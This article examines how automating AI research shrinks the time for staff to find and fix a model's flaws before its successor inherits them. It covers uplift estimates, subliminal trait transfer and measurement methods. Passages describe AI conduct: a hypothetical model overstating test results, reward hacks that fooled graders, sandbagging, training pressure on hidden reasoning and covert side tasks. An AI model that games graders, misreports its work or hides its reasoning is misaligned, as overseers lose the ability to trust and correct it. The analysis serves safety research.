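# How fast automated AI research could shrink the time available to fix mistakes

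## The two lengths of time being compared

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing AI, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, already depend on it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

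When a model helps to build its successor, meaning the next model the same developer trains, a flaw in the older model can end up in the newer one. Staff can prevent this by finding and fixing the flaw before the successor picks it up in training. If automation brings the successor sooner but fixes take as long as before, more flaws will get through. The severity of the problem therefore depends on how long the successor takes to pick up a flaw and how long staff take to find and fix it.

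In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell humans how to keep it under control. People often omit that condition when they quote the line. Good did not specify in this passage how long one round of redesign would take.

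Sixty years later, researchers began to estimate how long the loop takes. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes between AI that improves software, AI that improves chip designs, and AI and robots that build more chips. A round of software improvement is the quickest because its main delay is training a new model, whereas new chip factories take years.

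Company executives soon described the loop as a near prospect. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a 60% or greater chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later, Clark argued in a company post that each version of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, could produce the next without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling the pace of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down" in an interview with CBS News.

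### How a frontier model is made

In the first stage, pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing and code, and picks up most of its knowledge and general ability. This stage is slow. Davidson and colleagues put the training of a new leading model at about three months. Post-training then turns the network into a usable assistant or agent. Developers train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which a person, a program or another model scores the network's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Changes at this stage take much less time than a new pre-training run.

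During evaluation, the developer tests how the model behaves and what it can do, including anything dangerous. During internal deployment, the developer uses the model within the company, and at release it makes the model available to customers. These stages can overlap, since staff may work with an early version while post-training and evaluation continue.

Internal deployment matters more than release for how models inherit flaws, because a model can start shaping its successor on the first day staff use it, possibly months before anyone outside the company has seen it. Bodkin and colleagues observe that companies used frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra internally before the public could, and that rules triggered by public deployment don't cover the risks of this period.

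AI now does part of the work at most of these stages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model-building into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). On the engineering side, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. On the research side, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe models that help generate ideas, write experiments, produce training data and look for patterns in results. They found little data on how well AI monitors large training runs.

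People still supply most of the direction. Anthropic reports large gaps between Claude and skilled humans in choosing goals, and in August 2026 it rated Claude as leading 26% of its research and development work. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can meet that definition without understanding what they approve. A single model may therefore write some of its successor's code, generate some of its data and judge some of its tests, and people may approve this work without anyone having read it closely.

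### Available time, needed time and margin

Available time runs from a flawed model's first use until its successor's training has taken the flaw in. Needed time is how long people take to find the flaw, diagnose it, decide what to do and repair it. Both clocks start on the day of first use, whether or not anyone yet suspects a problem. The repair comes soon enough for the successor if

**time to find + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to repair < available time**

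The margin is available time minus needed time. Below zero, the repair comes too late for the successor.

In a hypothetical example, a developer post-trains Model A with a grader that reads A's written summary of each task but not the logs. Summaries that report success score well even when the logs show a failure, so A learns to overstate its test results. It does this in perhaps one summary out of twenty, and the rest are accurate.

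On day 0 staff start using Model A. Among other jobs, A grades thousands of example answers that the developer will use in the post-training of Model B. A gives high marks to answers that claim more success than they achieved, just as its own grader did. Pre-training of Model B is already under way and continues undisturbed. Post-training of B begins on day 130 and ends on day 150, by which time B has acquired A's habit. Available time is 150 days. (A's false reports could also mislead researchers into a poor choice of training method for B, and that route would have its own, probably earlier, deadline.)

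Meanwhile, on day 70, an engineer reruns one of A's experiments and cannot get the reported result. The team spends 25 days ruling out a broken test script and tracing the trouble back to A's post-training. Managers take another 10 days to agree to withdraw A from grading, because other projects depend on it. Staff then spend 30 days fixing the original grader, retraining A and grading the example answers again. The needed time is 70 + 25 + 10 + 30 = 135 days, which leaves a margin of 15 days.

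If Model B's post-training had ended on day 120, the same people doing the same work would have finished 15 days late. They could still act, but Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws in a trained model are costly to fix, because the developer has to retrain it, and may go undetected. By then, Model B might also have begun grading answers for Model C.

More than half of the needed time in this example passed before anyone knew there was a flaw. A developer can speed up a slow decision by holding a meeting sooner, but it has no comparable way to speed up the discovery of a fault that nobody has noticed. If nobody ever finds a flaw, the needed time has no upper limit, so no schedule is slow enough. Each flaw has its own margin, so a developer can have plenty of time to fix a crashing script but far too little to fix a subtle habit of the same model.

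### Two ways of losing time

The calendar interval between models can shrink, which reduces the time available to fix mistakes. Unless people also get faster, the margin falls by the same number of days.

Alternatively, the developer may keep its old schedule while each model becomes a bigger advance on the last. Pre-training may still take three months, and the company may still prefer two large launches a year. The inequality is then unchanged when measured in days, but the flaw passes into a much more capable system. Chan and colleagues argue that faster progress could raise the stakes of single decisions, since a decision to develop the next model might bring a far larger jump in capability than it does today. A habit of overstating test results is a nuisance in a model that runs small experiments under supervision, but much worse in one whose reports determine what the company believes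 about its own safety tests.

Bigger jumps may also lengthen the time needed to fix mistakes. Automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to review each week, and some of their results may be harder to understand. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight AI development needs and the oversight it gets, and they list factors that widen it and factors that narrow it. For instance, AI can narrow the gap by freeing researchers to spend more time on checking and by leaving far more detailed logs than a human colleague would.

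The progress multiple ties the two cases together. It is the number of times faster that capabilities advance than in a stated earlier period. If progress in that earlier period was steady, then

**size of jump compared with before = progress multiple × (new interval ÷ old interval)**

A developer that used to release a model every six months and now has a progress multiple of 2 can release every three months with jumps of the old size, every six months with jumps twice as large, or every four and a half months with jumps one and a half times as large. In the six-month case, release dates alone would not reveal the speedup, but the 135 days of needed time in the example would now span as much progress as 270 days did before.

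### Labour uplift and progress multiple

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the work human researchers get done. In public debate, people often confuse it with the progress multiple, which is normally much smaller.

The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published in April for Claude Mythos Preview shows how the confusion arises. Anthropic gave a productivity uplift of about 4x, and in the same document described the acceleration as well short of a doubling in the overall pace of its progress. Both statements can be true. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out the arithmetic, starting from a strict reading of "4x": AI help is worth as much to the company as having all its staff think, write, code and hold meetings four times faster with no AI at all. (Having four times as many staff would be worth much less, because people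 in parallel get in each other's way.)

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which run on a limited supply of chips. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guesses that the speed of algorithmic research rises with labour uplift to the power 0.55 when computing power for experiments stays fixed. A fourfold uplift would therefore make algorithmic research a little over 2.1 times as fast. Better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress on this estimate. The other third comes from making training runs larger, which faster researchers do not speed up. Overall progress would then be ⅔ × 2.1 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75, times as fast.

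Confusing labour uplift with the progress multiple can greatly distort estimates of the time left to correct mistakes. Suppose a developer used to need 180 days to achieve a given advance. At a progress multiple of 1.75, it needs about 103 days. Someone who mistook the labour uplift of 4 for the progress multiple would expect it to need 45 days.

Code output is a third quantity, and it tracks progress even less closely. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, estimated that an eightfold rise would imply a labour uplift of about 2.8 if researchers had spent half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else. The table applies Redwood Research's formula to that figure and to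 others in circulation.

| Labour uplift | Where the figure comes from | Speed of algorithmic research | Progress multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Redwood Research's own guess for Anthropic, April 2026 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 | Kwa, from code output | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Anthropic's productivity figure, read strictly | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | Uplift needed to double progress | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The calculation's main weakness is the exponent. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and over that range a labour uplift of 4 gives a progress multiple of 1.3 to 2.1. Estimates of the uplift needed to double progress vary even more. Redwood Research says about 5, and reads a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about 8. Anthropic wrote in April that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40 if the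 observed uplift was 4. Redwood Research doubted Anthropic's claim, and suggested that the survey behind the 4x figure might be measuring staff impressions more than any well-defined uplift.

The labour uplift can also be estimated by working backwards from the speed of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as over the previous twelve months. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasoned that if AI caused most of that speedup, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Labour and experiments contribute about equally to such improvements in Cotra's simple model, so the labour uplift has to be the square of that figure, or four to nine. Cotra then raised the estimate to around 10, because faster research uses up the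 easy ideas sooner and each further month at the doubled pace takes more work than the month before.

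## How a flaw reaches the next model, and how long that takes today

Faster progress leaves less time to fix a flaw, but how much less depends on how the flaw reaches the next model. A model can pass on a flaw through the training code it writes, the data it generates, the grades it gives while its successor trains, and the research advice people take from it. Some of these routes close months before the successor is ready, while others stay open until the last weeks of its training.

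### Four routes into a successor

Suppose a model writes a script that prepares text for pre-training, and the script silently drops every document over a certain length. The flaw enters the successor when training starts to use the script's output. Before then, an engineer can remove it by editing a few lines. After that, the developer has to go back to a copy of the network saved before the damage and retrain from there. If the script was in use from the first day, that means repeating the whole run. Until somebody notices the flaw, the same script may also go on to prepare data for the model after next.

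Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describes human review of changes to the company's shared codebases. An automated Claude reviewer also checks for common errors, security holes and differences between what a change is meant to do and what it does. Research code gets less of this checking because researchers merge it into the main codebase less consistently.

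Model-generated data can enter training at several stages. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on synthetic data from other models. Early in the process, it also used supervised learning, which trains a network to imitate examples, on transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned in a similar way from still earlier ones, so a habit can pass through several generations. Anthropic notes that training on a wide range of a model's transcripts often transfers its propensities. Deleting bad examples before training is easy if the developer recorded which model produced them. After training, the developer has to retrain from an earlier copy or add new training to counteract the habit, and the added training may only hide it.

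Grades affect the model later, during reinforcement learning. A flaw in the grader influences the model gradually over this stage, so staff can still limit the damage by replacing the grader partway through. After that, they have to fix the grader and repeat the affected training, which still costs much less than a new pre-training run. However, the flaw may be hard to detect. Anthropic tested its monitoring on a set of known reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The monitoring caught about 90% of them. In one of the hacks it did not catch reliably, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it.

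Research advice can be the earliest way a flaw reaches the next model. A model might report that one training method works better than another, and the team might adopt that method before pre-training begins. If the report was wrong, staff have to repeat the experiments, and they may have to restart pre-training if the decision shaped it. Anthropic expects its monitoring to work less well on suggesting hypotheses and interpreting results than on other parts of research.

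In April, Anthropic still considered human checking a moderate safeguard for safety research. It thought that when a project is a staff member's main priority, even a model underperforming on purpose would be unlikely to reverse the overall conclusion or to more than quadruple the time needed to implement an experiment correctly. A fourfold delay is long when new models arrive every few months. Anthropic also expects this safeguard to weaken as models become more reliable and people trust them with more. Its analysis covers only misaligned actions, but honest mistakes can reach the next model by any of the same routes.

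### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering generated data works only if the bad examples can be recognised. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They first described the experiments in 2025 and published them in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to favour a particular animal or tree, had this "teacher" produce purely numerical data, and trained a "student" model on that data. The student named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

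The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another test, Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher and removed any numbers with negative associations, but the student still produced harmful outputs.

The transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical account of this limit, which Tang, Anand and Paulo summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). It depends on both models starting from the same weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its love of owls. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the original model's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix recording how the output responds to a small change in each weight. Now take a fresh copy of the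 original and train it for one step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's output. Its weights move by

**step = η JᵀJΔ**

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher and will usually move towards it, whether the input is about owls, numbers or code. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and the guarantee disappears.

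Later experiments give conflicting results on how strict the limit is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of cat, dog or tiger preferences in either direction between two open models, OLMo and Qwen. Qwen students of a cat-loving OLMo teacher chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% for Qwen before training.

Tang and colleagues did find transfer between different models, but it was much weaker than between identical ones. They worked mostly with models of 160 million parameters and compared each student with control students whose teacher had no preferred animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students beat every control, with a median gain among those students of 35 percentage points in the probability of naming the teacher's preferred animal. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training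 data in a different order, 19% beat every control and the median gain was 0.8 points. A few students gained far more, including one that gained 61 points, so a different base model makes transfer less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Tang and colleagues also had the student write the text instead of the teacher, which only supplied its probabilities for each next word or word fragment. The student still picked up the preference, and in fewer training steps. This method resembles grading more than data generation, which suggests that grades might also pass on unrelated traits. But an ordinary reinforcement-learning score contains far less information than a full list of probabilities, so the effect could be much smaller.

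These experiments stop after one round of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten rounds. They trained a copy of Qwen to prefer owls, collected number sequences from it, and discarded any that contained words. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the rest and made that copy the next teacher. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. The share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, so after the first generation it shrank by an average of about a tenth of its previous value each time. Qwen without the owl training never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three starting teachers because an unusually large share of their outputs passed the filter, so the trait might fade sooner in a typical lineage.

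When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions that Qwen normally receives, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift towards the owl-loving teachers on every prompt. A developer that tests a repair in only one setting could wrongly conclude that the trait has gone. Testing only for the original trait is also risky, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can strengthen related traits in the student.

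It is unclear how far this applies to frontier models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning, which reduces computing needs by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer in one small model when they trained all its weights. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that a favourite animal is a simplistic trait, and a habit of overstating test results may not transfer in the same way.

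The risk is greatest when a developer post-trains the same pre-trained network twice to make two releases, because teacher and student then share a base. Removing suspicious examples may not be enough in that case, and staff may have to discard all the data the flawed model generated and produce it again, which takes more time.

### A grading fault that outlasted a model

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of cheating or bad intentions, which works best if training never rewards a model for making its reasoning look good. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given grading code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved graphical computer use, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The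 error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The fault was in the training system. A person could have introduced it as easily as a model, but it persisted as any faulty training code can. Nobody removed it after Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview was also trained with it, and the margin for that successor was negative.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that inspecting 100 random samples of what the grading code receives would probably have caught the fault in Opus 4.6. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that such a sample misses all of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Redwood Research guesses that noticing the fault should have taken a few hours of work, and that doing so might have kept it out of Mythos Preview. This check is much less likely to catch rare faults.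 A separate error in Opus 4.6 exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including one.

Fixing the code may not remove all its effects. Redwood Research warns that if developers use transcripts from the affected models to start training later ones, the later models could partly inherit a tendency to leave things out of their reasoning. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview. In one test of whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, its success rate in cases with long written reasoning was 3.8%, up from about 0% for earlier models. The error might have contributed to the increase, but so might the model's greater general ability.

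### When the clock starts and stops

The time available to fix a flaw starts when a model is first used, but outsiders often know only the release date. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review, the first it had held before wide internal use. It announced a limited release to partner organisations on 7 April, so counting from the release leaves out 42 days in which the model was already in use inside the company.

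Some models have no release date to count from. In August, Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that employees at both companies were worried about the safety of unreleased models. The more often companies keep their strongest models to themselves, the harder it is to tell from release dates which models are helping to build the next ones.

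The right end point depends on how the flaw reaches the next model. For a decision about pre-training design, the end point is the start of the successor's training, because changing the design after that means starting again. For grades, it is the end of post-training. The successor can begin passing the flaw to a third model later, when it is first used in research.

Mythos Preview and its successor, Claude Mythos 5, show how much these choices matter. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, 105 days after staff first used Mythos Preview. Its training had to finish before release, so the available time for this pair was less than 105 days, whichever route a flaw took. If Mythos 5 spent 42 days in internal use, as Mythos Preview did, staff started using it around 28 April, 63 days after they started using Mythos Preview.

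The time from staff getting wide access to one model to the start of the next model's training can even be negative. If Mythos 5 had its own pre-training run of about three months, that run began before staff had wide access to Mythos Preview. Bad advice from Mythos Preview would then have come too late to affect the design of the run, but could have harmed a later model. Code, data and grades from Mythos Preview could still have reached Mythos 5 during training.

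### What release dates show

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes Model 2 and, according to the blogger thezvi's post *Anthropic Risk Report*, covers events only up to 15 July, so Model 2 must have existed by then.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What the date marks | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Mythos Preview | First wide internal use | – |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | System card and limited release | 42 |
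| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | System card | 51 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | System card | 12 |
| By 15 July | Model 2 | Internal model in existence | 36 at most |

The three system cards are 51 and 12 days apart, which gives a median gap of about 32 days. This is a poor estimate of the time available to fix mistakes, because Anthropic concluded in the Opus 4.8 card that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Without Opus 4.8, the gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 is 63 days. Dates from one company over five months are also too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI and Google may work at a different pace.

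Even a complete list of releases would leave out the most important dates, because developers rarely announce when a training run begins or when staff start to use a new model. A four-month gap between releases could mean that the successor took four months to train, or that the company finished it after two months and used it privately for another two. Published risk reports provide some of this information, but only after a delay. Thezvi remarks that a report running a month behind events would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems quite out of date. If a successor arrives after 63 days, a month is about half the time between the two models.

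### Capability gains between named models

Counting releases is a rough way to measure progress, because the steps between models vary in size and some have no name. By thezvi's estimate, Model 2 is only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. This test is probably more relevant to how models pass on flaws through research work, and on it Mythos 5, the June release, was a step back from Mythos Preview.

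Several versions of a model can also share one name. After staff had used the February version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added reinforcement-learning tasks that penalised destructive shortcuts and attempts to gain extra access to computer systems. The version that partners received in April had been through this extra training. Staff therefore had a chance to fix flaws that post-training could correct before a successor model existed.

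An AI system can become more capable without its underlying model being retrained. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this happens. A developer can let the model use more computing power on each task, build better software around it (such as tools or teams of cooperating agents), or give it access to restricted data or equipment. In one example the paper cites, a method for using more computing power on each answer raised a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to the level of larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Such improvements can spread through a company in days and never appear in a list of releases.

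New software can make a model's old flaw more harmful. If a model tends to overstate results and engineers connect it to a system that runs a hundred experiments at once, the flaw will affect all hundred, even though the model's weights have not changed. New software can also expose a flaw for the first time. Anthropic thinks the remaining risk of undetected misalignment in Mythos Preview comes mainly from changes in how staff use it, such as heavy use of new internal software that draws out behaviour nobody has seen before. Staff would then discover the flaw long after the model's first use, when much of the time available to fix it had already passed.

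## Measuring how much AI speeds up coding and research tasks

The time between one model and the next depends partly on labour uplift, which is how much faster staff work with AI. Nobody can observe it directly, because the same staff can't do the same month's work twice, once with AI and once without. Companies and outside researchers estimate it from surveys of staff, controlled trials, tests in which AI does research by itself, and counts of code, which are the easiest to collect but the least informative about speed.

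### Counting code and agent hours

AI's share of a company's code depends on what counts as code. Anthropic based its figure of more than 80% for May 2026 on lines merged into its codebase that it could trace to Claude. Its leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* describes a similar gap at an earlier stage, when AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company but probably closer to 90% of all code of any use, including scripts that staff ran only once.

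Even an exact figure for the share of code AI writes gives little idea of the time saved. Suppose engineers spend half their time writing code, AI takes over 80% of the writing without using any of their time, and the amount of code stays the same. Their work now takes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 of the old time, so they are about 1.7 times as fast. If they had spent only a fifth of their time writing code, they would be about 1.2 times as fast. The company would report 80% in both cases, and the real gains would be smaller because people have to instruct the AI and check what it wrote.

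Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. Kwa puts them at 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. They reached eight times that level in the second quarter. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Kwa's conversion of that rise into a labour uplift of about 2.8 uses a standard economic formula:

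**labour uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time once spent coding)**

With half of all time once spent coding, an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This result hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other research work. It depends much more on whether a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In a 2025 trial by METR, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times the code, which gives an uplift of 2.1. Kwa gets 1.8 to 2.1 after also assuming that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. But if AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.83 would rise to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

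In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors at Anthropic a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes did not save four years of anyone's time.

The same problem affects estimates of how long AI-assisted work would have taken by hand. Epoch AI, a research group, had language models estimate this for the contributions of 41 core engineers to OpenAI's public Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which an engineer contributed produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, by the models' estimates, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would build less or build differently. METR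 (2026) used transcripts of seven of its own technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks they gave the agent. METR considers the true productivity gain substantially lower.

Code can also pass its tests and still be unusable. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that open-source maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches that recent agents wrote for a standard benchmark. Anthropic's staff have a better opinion of Claude's code. Many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026.

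Agent hours, like lines of code, are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

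### Asking staff

A survey can in principle measure the value of work, which a line count can't, because staff know which of their work matters. Anthropic's 4x figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. They compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording excludes the extra low-value tasks, but respondents had to imagine working without AI, which many of them no longer do. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower.

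The wording of a survey question can greatly change estimates of how much AI helps. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April, and asked about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the medians for the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected the speed estimates to be higher, because people use AI for tasks that are quick with AI but matter less. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project.

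METR doubts even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. METR's staff, who know its earlier research on how people misjudge these gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It found public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

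A weak survey can do more harm when a company bases a safety judgement on it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, lists several problems with the survey. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", meaning less than a 50% chance, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Staff also read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out.

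Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR thought this could push answers towards lower risk, though it had no reason to believe Anthropic had applied strong pressure. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, and METR objected that this counted a missing response as a no.

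METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but for other reasons, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any important field during months of public use. It also pointed out that AI could dramatically accelerate research while people still chose what to study. A survey about replacing researchers could miss that speedup.

### Controlled trials

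In a randomised trial, nobody has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, and this mismatch is a large part of why METR distrusts surveys.

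That result is out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw estimates in February.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
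| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both confidence intervals from the second trial include zero effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

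A trial can understate how much AI speeds up work if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, seven of them take 9 hours and three take 2 hours, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69 and the developer is 1.45 times as fast. If the developer keeps the three 2-hour tasks out of the trial, the researchers see the total fall from 70 hours to 63, a speedup of only 1.11 times.

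*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger gains among the tasks that entered the trial. The speedup was 6% on average, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. These differences fit METR's explanation, but analyzing the submitted tasks can't show how much AI would have sped up the ones that developers withheld.

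Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while they waited. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. Even a perfect trial of open-source developers would not show how much AI helps staff at a frontier company, who have stronger models and do different work.

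### Research tasks with a fixed target

Tests of AI working alone don't require recruiting people who are willing to work without it. They are most precise when the goal is to improve a single number. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude tries to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and that real training runs should not be expected to become 52 times as fast. The test is more useful for comparing models with one another and with a person on the same code.

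Anthropic also gave agents a more open problem from safety research, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. They worked a combined 800 hours, around ten times what two people work in a week, but they could run in parallel. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-size models.

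Research judgement is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how each session turned out, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that newer models are improving, but it doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because the 129 moments were picked for the researchers' poor choices.

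### Whole research projects

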